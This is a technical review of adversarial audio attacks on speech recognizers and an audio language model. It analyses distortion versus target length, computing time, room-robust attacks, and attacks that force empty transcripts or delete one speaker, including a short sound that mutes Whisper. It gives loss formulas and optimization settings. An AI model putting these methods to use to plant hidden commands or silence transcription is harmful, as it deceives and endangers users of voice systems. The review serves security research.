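Eisenhofer and colleagues attribute the falling ratio to the larger changes that more phones require, but they don't explain why it levels off. The required distortion may really reach a maximum. At 12 phones per second, the target is slightly faster than ordinary speech, so the attacker already has to replace nearly every sound in the recording. Adding more phones would change which sounds the attacker adds, but wouldn't necessarily take more energy.

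The levelling may also come from the limit of 1,000 steps. This attack doesn't search for the quietest perturbation that works, and each step tends to add noise. If longer targets take more steps, the noise increases with the phone rate until the attacks reach the limit. After that, harder targets lead to more errors rather than more noise.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, can also change the ratio considerably. When Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked speech without hearing thresholds, the lowest of their four learning rates gave the mean ratio of 5.80 dB. The highest gave −13.68 dB, about 19 dB lower, although all 50 attacks succeeded at both rates.

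Eisenhofer and colleagues don't report the success rate at each phone rate, which would help decide between the two explanations. If most attacks still succeed at 20 phones per second, the distortion has probably reached a maximum. If most fail, the limit on steps is the more likely cause. With only 20 attacks at each rate, a slow further decline could also be hard to see.

### Three commands of different lengths

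In *FAAG*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2022) concluded that target length isn't decisive for either success or distortion. For each target, they attacked DeepSpeech with 100 recordings from TIMIT, a collection of read sentences. They ran Carlini and Wagner's method for 1,000 steps on the whole recording, and also tried a faster version that alters only the opening and leaves the speaker's remaining words in place.

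| Target | Characters | Noise, whole recording altered | Noise, opening altered | Length of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "call john" | 9 | 27 dB | 33 dB | 30% of the recording |
| "call john smith" | 15 | 29 dB | 35 dB | 46% of the recording |
| "call john smith and david" | 25 | 32 dB | 35 dB | 70% of the recording |

"Call john" is listed as ten characters but has nine. Higher figures mean more noise. When the attack altered the whole recording, the noise rose by 5 dB over 16 characters, or about 0.3 dB per character. That is three times the 2018 slope and doesn't fit the conclusion that length hardly matters.

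Still, three targets are too few to establish how fast distortion grows with length. Miao and colleagues also compared three targets of 15 characters each, and the noise ranged from 26 to 29 dB, so the choice of words alone can make a difference of 3 dB.

Miao and colleagues chose the length of the opening so that the target had about as many characters per second as the speaker's own words. Longer targets therefore got longer openings, and the noise rose by only 2 dB from the shortest target to the longest. This matches Carlini and Wagner's earlier description, in which the noise grows with the target if the recording stays the same length, but hardly changes if both grow together.

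The comparison also supports their claim that longer recordings are easier to attack. In every test with 100 recordings, altering the whole recording took 3 to 7 dB less noise than altering the opening, even though it also meant removing all of the speaker's other words. In one of these tests, which used randomly chosen voice commands, the averages were 28.38 dB for the whole recording and 33.11 dB for the opening.

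### A different formula and a looser test

The decibel figures in *FAAG* don't have the same meaning as Carlini and Wagner's. The printed formula for the final distortion compares the altered recording with the original, instead of comparing the perturbation with the original:

distortion = 20 · log10( max|x + δ| ) − 20 · log10( max|x| )

If the recording peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 282, the altered recording peaks at no more than 10,282, and the formula gives at most 0.24 dB. A result of 30 dB would require the altered recording to peak 32 times as high as the original.

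Miao and colleagues probably used a different measure, the absolute level of the perturbation's largest sample, 20 · log10(max|δ|). On that scale, 27 dB is about 22 steps and 35 dB about 56, both plausible for a quiet attack. The 84.56 dB they report for an attack designed to work through a loudspeaker would be about 16,900 steps, which is very loud but still fits into a 16-bit file. This reading is a guess, but it agrees with their description of higher figures as more distortion.

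The success rate is 100% minus the character error rate, which is less strict than requiring an exact match, so a transcription with one wrong letter still counts as mostly successful. When the attack altered the whole recording, the success rate rose from 84.44% to 89.07% and then 95.47% as the target got longer, which makes long targets look easier to force.

The trend mostly disappears if we count wrong characters instead. An error rate of 15.56% on nine characters is 1.4 wrong characters, 10.93% on 15 characters is 1.6, and 4.53% on 25 characters is 1.1. The error rate fell mainly because each mistake counts for less in a longer target. The average also doesn't show how many attacks produced the exact target. Even with an average accuracy of 95.47%, most attacks could have had a letter wrong.

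### Removing a few frames

Miao and colleagues also tested an altered opening that was slightly too short. They removed the frames that one character would normally take and did ten runs on each of ten recordings. They added either "and" or two spaces to separate the target from the speaker's next words.

| Ending | Noise, normal opening | Noise, shortened opening | Success rate, normal | Success rate, shortened |
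|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 30.87 dB | 36.28 dB | 90.37% | 89.11% |
| two spaces | 38.55 dB | 43.01 dB | 94.7% | 93.33% |

The shorter opening raised the noise by about 5 dB, which makes the perturbation's peak 1.7 to 1.9 times as high. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the increase is too large to be a general rule. At an ordinary speaking pace, one character takes only three or four frames. If losing that many frames always added 5 dB, shortening the recording by the length of ten characters would add 50 dB. Yet when Miao and colleagues altered less than half of the recording, the noise was only 5 to 7 dB higher than when they altered all of it.

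With only ten recordings, the results may depend heavily on where the cut falls, because losing a few frames might remove a sound that the attacker could have used. When Miao and colleagues changed the length of the opening more gradually, on one recording, they found no consistent effect on the noise. At one length, the noise was even about 7 dB lower than when they altered the whole recording. They suggest that the sounds in the opening matter more than its length.

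The choice of ending had a larger effect than the missing frames. Adding "and" took about 7 dB less noise than adding two spaces, although it made the target longer. Miao and colleagues infer that turning a letter into a space takes more change than turning it into another letter.

### From three characters to 134

Dar and colleagues tested a much wider range of lengths on DeepSpeech, using 16 targets of 3 to 134 characters. They tried each target on one recording from each of the 109 speakers. The mean signal-to-noise ratio for a target ranged from about 40 dB to about 15 dB. They associate the lowest ratios with long targets, including one of 108 characters and one of 111.

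If the 40 dB is for the shortest targets, the ratio fell by about 25 dB over roughly 105 characters, or 0.24 dB per character. This ratio doesn't convert into relative peak distortion, but making the same perturbation louder changes both by the same number of decibels, so the slopes are easier to compare than the levels. The slope here lies between Carlini and Wagner's 0.1 dB per character and the 0.3 dB from the three commands in *FAAG*.

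The targets differ in wording as well as length. Many of the longer ones are pangrams or other sentences full of rare letters, with unlikely word sequences such as "quantum driven flux engines jam". The decoder may favour more common words, which would make these sentences harder to force than ordinary prose of the same length.

The results also cover fewer speakers for the longer targets. The companion page, *Identity Drift Analysis*, gives the numbers for all 16 targets. The first eight have results for all 109 speakers. The table compares the longest of these, "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", with the last eight, and includes the time DeepSpeech needs to output each target.

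| Target begins with | Place in the list | Characters | Shortest possible recording | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the quick brown fox" | 4 | 44 | 0.88 s | 109 |
| "pack my box" | 9 | 39 | 0.78 s | 95 |
| "glib jocks quiz" | 10 | 34 | 0.68 s | 95 |
| "a mad boxer" | 11 | 68 | 1.40 s | 95 |
| "just before twilight" | 12 | 108 | 2.18 s | 81 |
| "twelve jolly grizzlies" | 13 | 120 | 2.50 s | 55 |
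| "quantum driven flux" | 14 | 123 | 2.50 s | 47 |
| "while whispering winds" | 15 | 134 | 2.74 s | 55 |
| "kindly expedite bizarre" | 16 | 111 | 2.26 s | 72 |

Dar and colleagues don't explain why the numbers fall. They write only that they attempted every pair, and that 109 speakers and 16 targets give the maximum number of pairs.

The limit of one character per frame could explain some of the losses among the longest targets. These targets need recordings of 2.2 to 2.7 seconds, and a short spoken sentence may not last that long. The number of speakers also tends to fall as the required time increases.

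But the limit can't explain the 14 speakers missing for the targets with 34 and 39 characters, because all 109 recordings had room for 44 characters. It also can't explain why the 134-character target has more speakers than the 123-character one, because any recording with room for the longer target also has room for the shorter one.

The order of the list may help explain why some targets have fewer speakers. The first eight targets each have 109 speakers, and the next three each have 95, although one of those three is twice as long as another. Perhaps Dar and colleagues ran the later targets separately, with 14 fewer speakers. If so, the further losses among the longest targets could come from recordings that were too short or attacks that failed.

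If the missing results are failed attacks, the averages for the long targets include only the recordings that were easier to attack. The true effect of length would then be larger than the fall from 40 to 15 dB.

### Longer targets on recent models

No published study appears to have measured how distortion grows with target length on the recognizers of 2025 and 2026. Recent tests instead limit the perturbation and count how often the attack succeeds.

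*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* reports a test of targets from 2 to 32 words long on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts audio. All the recordings lasted 25 seconds. The attack always succeeded with targets of up to eight words, became less reliable at 15 to 20, and broke down at 32.

The model generates its output one token at a time, so a longer target gives it more chances to depart from the intended text. A lack of room in the recording can't explain the difficulty with longer targets. A person speaking at 150 words per minute says about 62 words in 25 seconds, and even the longest target needed only about half that rate.

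If each word had the same independent chance of failing, success would decline more gradually than it did. A 50% success rate at 16 words would imply 71% at eight words and 25% at 32. The attack instead succeeded every time at eight words and broke down at 32, which fits better with an attack that had reached its limit on noise or optimization steps. The test used only three recordings, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

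Longer recordings help some attacks but can hinder those that only have to corrupt the transcript, without forcing a chosen text. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), the success rate of such an attack on LibriSpeech fell from 91.2% for medium-length recordings to 74.9% for long ones, and from 89.7% to 63.1% in a second setup. The paper's explanation is that a good recognizer can use the additional context to recover some of the words.

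The success rate was 95% to 98% at every length on Common Voice, where the recognizer had a word error rate of 26% even without an attack. When context helps a recognizer recover the original words, it makes errors harder for an attacker to cause. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, however, a longer recording gave the attacker more sounds to keep or silence.

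## Computing time, from an hour to seconds

In 2018, one adversarial example took about an hour to compute. Four years later, Miao and colleagues reported about ten seconds. Their own contribution, altering only the opening of the recording, made the attack about two to four times as fast. The rest of the speedup came from running fewer optimization steps, each requiring less computation. Their test of success was also looser.

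### What the attacker pays for

Each optimization step has a forward pass, in which the recognizer processes the altered recording, and a backward pass, which works out how each sample affects the loss. Updating the perturbation afterwards takes very little time. The total is roughly

computing time = iterations × versions of the recording per iteration × time for one forward and backward pass

The middle factor equals 1 if the attacker feeds the finished file directly into the recognizer. It is larger if the perturbation must still work when played aloud in a room, because the attacker then simulates several rooms and may run a pass for each.

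A pass takes longer for a longer recording. DeepSpeech's recurrent layer needs the result for one frame before it can process the next, so even a graphics card can't process all the frames at once, and doubling the recording's length roughly doubles the time. Whisper is an exception because it pads short recordings to 30 seconds, so the part of the network that processes the audio takes as long for a one-second clip as for a 30-second one.

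The length of the target hardly affects computing time if the number of iterations is fixed. Miao and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's method for 1,000 iterations on each of 100 recordings. The whole set took 70 minutes 25 seconds for a nine-character target and 71 minutes 49 seconds for a 25-character one. A longer target may still need more iterations before it appears in the transcript.

### One hour for one example, minutes for each of ten

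*Audio Adversarial Examples* reports an hour of computing on a single NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. If that hour covers the maximum of 5,000 iterations, each took 0.72 seconds. At that rate, the 20,000 iterations used on music would take four hours. The hour probably doesn't include the second pass that made the perturbations quieter, because Carlini and Wagner give the figure before they introduce that pass.

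A graphics card performs thousands of calculations in parallel, and a single short recording doesn't use its full capacity. Carlini and Wagner therefore computed ten examples at once, which reduced the time to "only a few minutes" per example. If a batch of ten takes the same hour as one example, the average is six minutes each.

This average measures throughput, the number of examples an attacker can produce in a given time. All ten examples are finished only at the end of the hour, so the first isn't ready after six minutes. Throughput matters to someone preparing thousands of recordings in advance, but someone who needs one particular recording quickly still has to wait the full hour, because batching doesn't shorten it.

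After the batch, Carlini and Wagner had to fine-tune each example individually, which they attribute to "implementation difficulties". They don't say how long this took or whether the few minutes include it.

Schönherr and colleagues say the same attack takes hours because it often fails to converge and needs several starting points. Carlini and Wagner mention no such restarts in their paper.

### Under two minutes on a processor

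Schönherr and colleagues needed less than two minutes to run 500 iterations on a ten-second recording, using a six-core Intel Core i7-4960X processor and no graphics card. That is less than 0.24 seconds per iteration, a third of the 2018 figure for DeepSpeech. Kaldi uses a different neural network, so little can be concluded about the two attacks from this difference. The attack on Kaldi also fixes the timing of the target in advance, so it doesn't have to sum over all the alignments at every step.

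The abstract of their paper gives a success rate of up to 98% "with a computational effort of fewer than two minutes", but the two figures come from different settings. The 98% comes from the experiment with 100 random pairs of recordings and targets, in which each attack could run for up to 5,000 iterations. At the speed they report, 5,000 iterations on a ten-second file could take almost 20 minutes.

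Most attacks didn't need that long. Schönherr and colleagues checked the transcript after every 100 iterations and stopped as soon as it matched the target. They describe the success rate as very high even below 500 iterations and recommend not running more. But when they allowed no noise above the hearing thresholds, an attack might need 500 or 1,000 iterations.

They also compared 500 and 1,000 iterations on 72 speech recordings. As before, the allowance is how far the perturbation could exceed the hearing thresholds, and φ measures the audible noise.

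| Allowance | Word error rate, 500 iterations | Word error rate, 1,000 iterations | φ, 500 iterations | φ, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no thresholds used | 2.14% | 1.79% | 10.11 dB | 10.80 dB |
| 50 dB | 6.96% | 3.93% | 6.67 dB | 7.42 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 5.00% | 6.53 dB | 7.54 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 7.50% | 5.88 dB | 6.85 dB |

With an allowance of 30 to 50 dB, doubling the computing time roughly halved the errors but added about 1 dB of audible noise. Raising the allowance instead was often better. An allowance of 50 dB with 500 iterations took half the time of 30 dB with 1,000 iterations and gave slightly fewer errors and slightly less noise.

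In Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, by contrast, extra time reduces the noise, because the optimizer keeps going after the first success and uses the remaining iterations to find a quieter perturbation. A short running time on Kaldi usually means that the attack succeeded early, but on DeepSpeech it may mean that the attacker accepted more noise than necessary.

### Altering only the opening

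The method in *FAAG* saves time by making the recording shorter during the optimization. Miao and colleagues first run the recognizer on the original to find out how many frames the speaker takes per character. They then cut off an opening long enough for the target at the same pace:

frames in the opening = (frames in the recording ÷ characters in its transcript) × characters in the target

Suppose a four-second recording has 200 frames and a 50-character transcript, or four frames per character. "Call john smith" has 15 characters, plus two spaces to separate it from the speaker's next words. At four frames each, these 17 characters give an opening of 68 frames, or 1.36 seconds. The attacker runs Carlini and Wagner's method on this opening alone, then attaches the other 2.64 seconds unchanged.

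Miao and colleagues stopped after 1,000 iterations, both with their own method and when altering the whole recording for comparison. They report the total time for 100 recordings on one TITAN XP graphics card. Dividing by 100 gives the averages in the table.

| Target | Time, whole recording | Time, opening only | Length of the opening | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "call john" | 42 s | 11 s | 30% | 75% |
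| "call john smith" | 42 s | 16 s | 46% | 63% |
| "call john smith and david" | 43 s | 25 s | 70% | 43% |
| random voice commands | 30 s | 13 s | not given | 59% |

Computing time fell by a slightly larger proportion than the length of the audio. The paper's reported saving of "around 60%" is therefore typical of a target about half as long as the speaker's own sentence, and a target as long as the original would save no time.

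With the shortened opening, ten examples took 26 minutes on the workstation's 16-core processor alone, or 2.6 minutes each. The abstract gives the time per example as about two minutes. For the whole recording, the paper gives 60 minutes in one table and 70 in another.

Miao and colleagues needed about 42 seconds per example even when they altered the whole recording, compared with an hour in 2018. They ran a fifth as many iterations, and each iteration was 17 times as fast, taking 0.042 seconds instead of 0.72. The hardware can't explain much of the speedup per iteration, since the TITAN XP and the GTX 1080 Ti belong to the same generation and have similar speeds.

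Batching might explain the difference. If Carlini and Wagner's batches of ten took an hour, each example took 0.072 seconds per iteration, which is much closer to 0.042. Miao and colleagues may also have processed several recordings together, in which case their times measure throughput too. Shorter recordings and more efficient code could also have contributed.

### What the faster attack gives up

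When the attack altered only the opening, success rates ranged from 85.11% to 95.52%. These rates count correct characters rather than exact transcripts. The target also needs to appear only at the start of the transcript, and the speaker's remaining words still follow it. This may be enough for a voice assistant that acts on the first command it hears.

The unaltered speech after the opening also interferes with the last word of the target, because the recognizer uses context. Average accuracy was 81.19% with a single space as separator and over 90% with two spaces or the word "and".

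The method works only at the beginning of a recording. When Miao and colleagues put "call john smith" at the end, the success rate stayed below 25%, and the recognizer usually missed the word "call". In the middle, the attack didn't work at any length they tried. They attribute this to DeepSpeech's language model, which uses the preceding words to estimate what is likely to come next.

Stopping after 1,000 iterations probably lowers quality as well, since the optimizer has less time to lower the cap. How much is unclear, because the distortion figures in *FAAG* are on a different scale from the 2018 figures.

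### Hiding the noise

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yao Qin and colleagues attacked Google's Lingvo, which has an attention decoder. They found it difficult to force the target transcription while keeping the noise under the hearing thresholds, so they split the attack into two stages.

The first stage takes 1,000 iterations and searches for a small perturbation that produces the target, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. The second stage takes 4,000 iterations, drops the cap on the perturbation's largest sample, and adds a penalty for noise above the hearing thresholds. Every 20 iterations, if the transcript still matches the target, the attack raises the penalty's weight by 20%. Every 50 iterations, it lowers the weight by 20% if the transcript no longer matches.

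The total of 5,000 iterations equals the maximum in Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack, so hiding the noise didn't require more, although the paper gives no running times or hardware. All 1,000 examples produced the exact target. Listeners judged the altered recording identical to the original 76% of the time, compared with 24% for examples made by the older method and 85% for two copies of the same file.

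### Surviving a room

Making the examples withstand echoes took more computation. Qin and colleagues used 2,000 iterations to find a perturbation that worked in one simulated room at a time, and 4,000 more to make it work in ten random rooms. To hide the noise as well, they ran another 4,000 and then 6,000, for a total of 16,000.

The number of passes may be far higher. The later stages test the perturbation in ten rooms, and if each iteration also computes the gradient for all ten, the total is 142,000 passes. The resulting perturbations produced the exact target in about half of the attempts in new simulated rooms. For 19% of the examples that had already been adapted to rooms, the extra 10,000 iterations never found a quieter version that worked in at least eight of ten rooms.

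Yakura and Sakuma tested their examples in a real room. They collected 615 recordings of how different rooms echo and used a random selection of them in the optimization. Their paper doesn't give the computing time, hardware or number of iterations.

Yakura and Sakuma spent "more than 18 hours" on playback for each combination of recording and target, though *FAAG* cites the figure as computing time. They saved 500 intermediate versions of each example and played each one ten times, with pauses of several seconds, for a total of 5,000 plays at about 13 seconds each. A faster graphics card wouldn't shorten this, because the sound has to play in real time.

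Yakura and Sakuma's method took 30 minutes when Miao and colleagues ran it, or 21 minutes when they altered only the opening. They generated 20 versions for each of ten recordings and kept the best, but they don't say whether the time covers one version or all 20. They fed the files directly into the recognizer, so these times include no playback.

### Eleven hours for a quieter attack in 2026

The most recent running times come from Alexey Protopopov's *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*. The attack minimizes

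loss = CTC loss + λ · noise above the hearing thresholds

The attack starts with λ at zero, so it optimizes only for the target text. Every ten iterations, it checks the transcripts in more than 700 simulated rooms. If all the transcripts match the target, it raises λ by a fixed amount. It therefore has to find a working example repeatedly, under increasingly strict limits.

Protopopov also tested the attack without some of the simulated disturbances. The success rates come from playing each example ten times through a portable loudspeaker and recording it with a laptop.

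| Simulated disturbances | Time, λ = 0 | Time, λ = 0.15 | Success, λ = 0 | Success, λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.0 h | 11.5 h | 0% | 40% |
| without loudspeaker and microphone | 1.4 h | 8.2 h | 0% | 20% |
| without rooms | 0.3 h | 1.1 h | 0% | 0% |
| without time shifts | 0.5 h | 5.0 h | 0% | 10% |

With all the disturbances, the stricter limit on noise took 11.5 times as long. Protopopov had planned to continue until λ reached 1, but gave up because the number of iterations seemed to grow exponentially. If every increase of 0.15 multiplied the time by 11.5, reaching 1 would take more than a thousand years. Two data points are far too few for a forecast, but they show why a somewhat faster card wouldn't have solved the problem. At the levels he reached, listeners could still hear the perturbation as noise.

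The stricter limit also raised the success rate from 0% to 40%, which Protopopov hadn't expected. The example with λ at 0.15 went through many more iterations, each with new random time shifts, and this alone could have made it more reliable, even if hiding the noise had no effect. Running the attack for 11.5 hours with λ fixed at zero would test this.

With all the disturbances, 10,000 iterations took just over two days on an unspecified graphics card, or about 17 seconds each. At that rate, the one-hour example needed about 200 iterations and the 11.5-hour example about 2,400. The rooms account for most of the computing time, since each iteration runs the recognizer more than 700 times.

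### Which times can be compared

The table lists the attacks for which the papers give a time or a number of iterations. "Exact" means the transcript must match the target completely.

| Attack | Iterations | Hardware | Time per example | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, one at a time | up to 5,000 | GTX 1080 Ti | about 1 hour | exact |
| Carlini and Wagner, ten at once | up to 5,000 | GTX 1080 Ti | a few minutes on average | exact |
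| Schönherr and colleagues, ten-second file | 500 | 6-core processor | under 2 minutes | word error rate |
| Miao and colleagues, whole recording | 1,000 | TITAN XP | 30 to 43 seconds | correct characters |
| Miao and colleagues, opening only | 1,000 | TITAN XP | 11 to 25 seconds | correct characters, target at the start |
| Qin and colleagues, hidden noise | 5,000 | not given | not given | exact |
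| Qin and colleagues, hidden noise and rooms | 16,000 | not given | not given | exact in simulated rooms |
| Protopopov, λ = 0 | about 200 | unnamed graphics card | 1.0 hour | exact in over 700 simulated rooms |
| Protopopov, λ = 0.15 | about 2,400 | unnamed graphics card | 11.5 hours | exact in over 700 simulated rooms |

The two rows for Miao and colleagues give the best comparison of methods, because the recognizer, hardware and number of iterations are the same. Protopopov's two rows show how a stricter limit on noise affects computing time, and Carlini and Wagner's show the effect of batching. Different papers also use different recognizers, recordings and tests of success, so the table doesn't show, for example, that the attack on Kaldi is slower than *FAAG*.

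Protopopov's experiment also gives a rough estimate of how long an ordinary attack would take on recent hardware. Seventeen seconds for 700 rooms is about 0.025 seconds per pass, compared with 0.072 seconds in Carlini and Wagner's batches. At that rate, 5,000 passes would take about two minutes. A single attack would probably take longer, because a card handles 700 versions together more efficiently than one alone. The number of iterations hasn't fallen much. Pizarro and colleagues still used 4,000 for most of their attacks in 2026.

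### A single pass instead of a search

Another way to save time is to train a second neural network, called a generator, to produce perturbations. Once trained, it takes a recording and outputs a perturbation in a single forward pass. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes this for live audio and cites the one-hour figure as an example of how slow optimization can be. The generator learns to imitate the results of a conventional attack, but its running time doesn't depend on that attack's speed.

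To keep up with live audio at 16,000 samples per second, a generator that produces one sample at a time must produce each within 62.5 microseconds. If a pass takes 10 milliseconds, the generator must produce at least 160 samples per pass, and so must fix their values further in advance.

*Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model* (2020) reports that its generative model produces a perturbation in 0.05 seconds. Two iterative attacks with similar success rates took between 1.36 and 10.74 seconds, and a single iteration of either took about 0.065 seconds. A single-step attack was as fast as the model but succeeded much less often.

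These times are for classifiers that recognize spoken commands, speakers or types of sound. A classifier chooses from a fixed list, so the generator can learn a separate internal pattern for each possible target. Without these patterns, the attacker would have to train one generator per target, which together would take up 259 megabytes for the speaker classifier and 23.8 megabytes for each of the other two. Neither approach carries over directly to full transcription, where the number of possible sentences is practically unlimited. The generator would need to take the target text as an input and determine where each letter fits in the recording. Iterative attacks find these positions by trial and error.

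The 0.05 seconds also exclude training time, so the generator saves time overall only if the attacker needs many examples. If training took ten hours and each conventional attack took 40 seconds, the generator would save time only after about 900 recordings. With the reusable prefixes in *GhostPrefix*, Liu and colleagues avoid even the single pass, so each further recording needs no computing time, but a new sentence requires a new search.

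## Forcing silence and deletion, 2018 to 2026

An attacker can also aim for an empty transcript. This only requires stopping the recognizer from outputting the letters it would otherwise find, whereas forcing a sentence usually requires adding sounds that the recording doesn't contain.

### Why silence is cheap with CTC

A CTC recognizer outputs nothing if the blank has the highest score in every frame. At an ordinary pace of 15 characters per second, only about 15 of DeepSpeech's 50 frames per second need a new character, and the rest hold blanks or repeats. Networks trained with CTC tend to fill most of the remaining frames with blanks, so the attacker mainly has to change the frames where a letter scores highest.

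The attacker doesn't have to choose an alignment either, because the empty text has only one, with a blank in every frame, and the network already outputs blanks more often than any other symbol. Targets at DeepSpeech's full rate also have only one alignment, but it has a letter in every frame.

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner found that their ordinary attack works with an empty target. They got slightly better results by accepting spaces as well as blanks, since a transcript made up only of spaces looks empty to a reader. Their loss for silence adds up one term per frame:

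loss = Σ max( highest score of any letter − higher score of blank and space, 0 )

(The printed formula reverses the two scores, as does the formula for their second-pass loss.) A frame adds nothing to the loss once the blank or the space scores highest.

Suppose that in one frame the letter "e" has a score of 4.0, the space 3.5 and the blank 2.0. If only the blank counted as silence, the attacker would have to close a gap of 2.0 between the blank and the "e". Counting the space as silence too reduces the gap to 0.5. Frames between words need no change if the space already has the highest score. In a five-second recording with 250 frames, about 2 × 10^75 sequences of blanks and spaces count as silence, instead of one.

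Carlini and Wagner report that they could make the recognizer transcribe any phrase as silence with a relative peak distortion below −45 dB. Forcing a sentence required −31 dB on average, so the distortion needed for silence was at least 14 dB quieter, a factor of five in peak amplitude.

It may be fairer to compare with the −38 dB they reached for sentences in the second pass, because that pass used a similar loss. That makes the gap 7 dB, a factor of 2.2. But −45 dB appears to be an upper limit, while −31 and −38 dB are means, so the difference between the averages could be larger.

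The paper doesn't give the number of silenced recordings or the decoder used. This loss requires only a narrow lead in every frame, so some silenced recordings might produce text again if decoded with beam search, as in the earlier two-frame example.

### Deleting one speaker out of two

Fang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, deleted one speaker from the transcript of two people talking at once. A human listener still hears both voices, but the recognizer transcribes only the one the attacker selected.

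They used ten synthetic voice commands, such as "open the door" and "call my wife", which gave 90 ordered pairs. They scaled both commands in each pair to the same peak, added them together, and ran up to 500 optimization steps. The loss had three terms. On a CTC recognizer, the first was the CTC loss for the selected command. The second rewarded a frequency pattern similar to that of the selected voice alone, and the third kept the perturbation small.

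The attack produced exactly the selected command for all 90 pairs on each of four recognizers. The mean plain signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 28.29 dB on Citrinet to 37.15 dB on Conformer-CTC. The ratio also varied widely with the choice of commands, from 22.88 to 48.46 dB across individual pairs on Conformer-CTC.

Fang and colleagues compared their attack with several others on Conformer-CTC, including Carlini and Wagner's method and a simple attempt to drown out the unwanted voice.

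| Method | Audio at the start | Exact matches | Mean signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | both voices | 100% | 37.15 dB |
| Raising the volume of the selected voice | both voices | 62.22% | 8.21 dB |
| Carlini and Wagner's method | unwanted voice only | 44.44% | 15.82 dB |

The paper presents the results as evidence for the new method, but Carlini and Wagner's method had a harder task. It started from audio of the unwanted command alone and had to replace that command with the selected one, whereas the new attack started from audio that contained both. The 21 dB gap therefore partly reflects how much less distortion it takes to delete words than to replace them. About 3 dB of it comes from the louder starting audio, because two voices together have roughly twice the power of one. Differences between the methods may account for some of the rest.

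Raising the volume is a better comparison for the optimized perturbation, because both methods start from the same mixture and have the same goal. The optimized perturbation succeeded more often, and its ratio was 29 dB higher.

These ratios don't convert into relative peak distortion, so we can't tell whether deleting one voice takes more distortion than the −45 dB needed to delete everything. Overlapping voices are also a special case. Deleting just the word "not" from one person's sentence would change its meaning, but Fang and colleagues didn't test deletions of this kind. Carlini and Wagner measured complete deletion and complete replacement on the same scale, but not the removal of a chosen word.

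### One token instead of every frame

To silence a ten-second recording on DeepSpeech, an attacker must control all 500 frames. If the recognizer uses an attention decoder, the attacker only has to make the end-of-text token come first. The decoder then stops, and the transcript is empty however long the recording is.

*Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows how much an attack's success depends on the decoder. The team built three recognizers with the same type of network for processing audio, but gave one an attention decoder, one a transducer and one a CTC output. For each, they computed a four-second sound meant to force the target transcription from any recording. They either overlaid it on the beginning of the speech or inserted it before the speech. The table gives the success rates on 2,620 clean LibriSpeech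 recordings.

| Recognizer | Empty target, sound added | Empty target, sound before speech | "thank you", sound added | "thank you", sound before speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention decoder | 99.35% | 99.54% | 98.74% | 99.92% |
| Transducer | 14.66% | 41.18% | 1.85% | 35.65% |
| CTC | 3.28% | 1.26% | 0% | 0% |

The low figures for CTC are consistent with Carlini and Wagner's result. They computed each perturbation for a single recording and applied it to the whole length. Here the same four-second sound had to work on any recording, and a CTC recognizer keeps producing letters from the speech that follows the sound.

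Attacks on the transducer also succeeded far less often on recordings longer than four seconds when the sound overlapped the speech. The length of the recording made little difference when the sound came before the speech. Lu and colleagues suspect that the sound puts the transducer into a bad internal state that carries over into the speech.

They plotted which parts of a recording influenced each token the attention decoder produced. The decoder used only the beginning of the recording, where the sound was, then output the target and the end-of-text token.

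The sound that forced an empty transcript on this recognizer was also quieter than the one that forced text. When the sound came before the speech, the relative peak distortion was −31 dB for the empty target and −24 dB for "thank you". When it was added to the speech, the figures were −8 and −1 dB. But Lu and colleagues let the sound use the full 16-bit range and didn't try to keep it quiet, so the 7 dB difference isn't a measurement of the minimum distortion needed.

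A perturbation computed for one recording rarely works on others. Five perturbations, each computed from a single recording to force an empty transcript, silenced only 0.7% of the clean test recordings on average.

The 2026 attack by Cheng and colleagues suppresses the end-of-text token instead of forcing it, which prolongs spoken replies.

### A short sound that mutes Whisper

Vyas Raina, Rao Ma and colleagues applied the idea to Whisper in *Muting Whisper*. They describe muting as a goal nobody had considered before, although Carlini and Wagner had already used an empty target, as had Lu and colleagues. Their new finding was how short and quiet a reusable sound could be and still mute a widely used recognizer.

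Whisper's decoder starts with control symbols for the language and the task, and then chooses its first output token. Raina and colleagues searched for one sound a that makes the end-of-text token as probable as possible in that position for all their training recordings:

maximize Σ log P( first token = end of text | a followed by recording j )

Raina and colleagues trained the sound on 2,864 LibriSpeech recordings and tested it on 2,939 others. It lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples, and no sample may exceed 2% of full scale, which is 655 steps in a 16-bit file. That limit is 24 dB below a recording that peaks at 10,000. The sound is therefore much louder than Carlini and Wagner's perturbation for silence, and it plays before the speech, with nothing to mask it. They think it probably sounds like static.

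Each version of Whisper needed its own sound. The table shows the share of test recordings with an empty transcript and the training time on an NVIDIA A100 graphics card.

| Version | Parameters | English-only | Multilingual | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 39 million | 99.7% | 99.6% | 0.45 hours |
| base | 74 million | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.92 hours |
| small | 244 million | 98.6% | 98.7% | 2.6 hours |
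| medium | 769 million | 99.5% | 97.8% | 8.4 hours |

Larger models took longer to attack but were only slightly more resistant. Raina and colleagues did not test the largest version. A random sound of the same length had no effect. They also confirmed that their sound didn't trigger Whisper's built-in check for recordings without speech, so the empty transcripts came from the end-of-text token.

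The failures were mostly long recordings. On the multilingual tiny version, their transcripts averaged 75 words without the attack and 11 with it, while the successes averaged 18 words without it. Whisper's 30-second window may explain this, because 75 words take about 30 seconds to say, and the attack sound is only in the first window, so it would not affect speech in a second. On the medium version, the failures averaged 43 words, or about 17 seconds, so most of them must have another cause.

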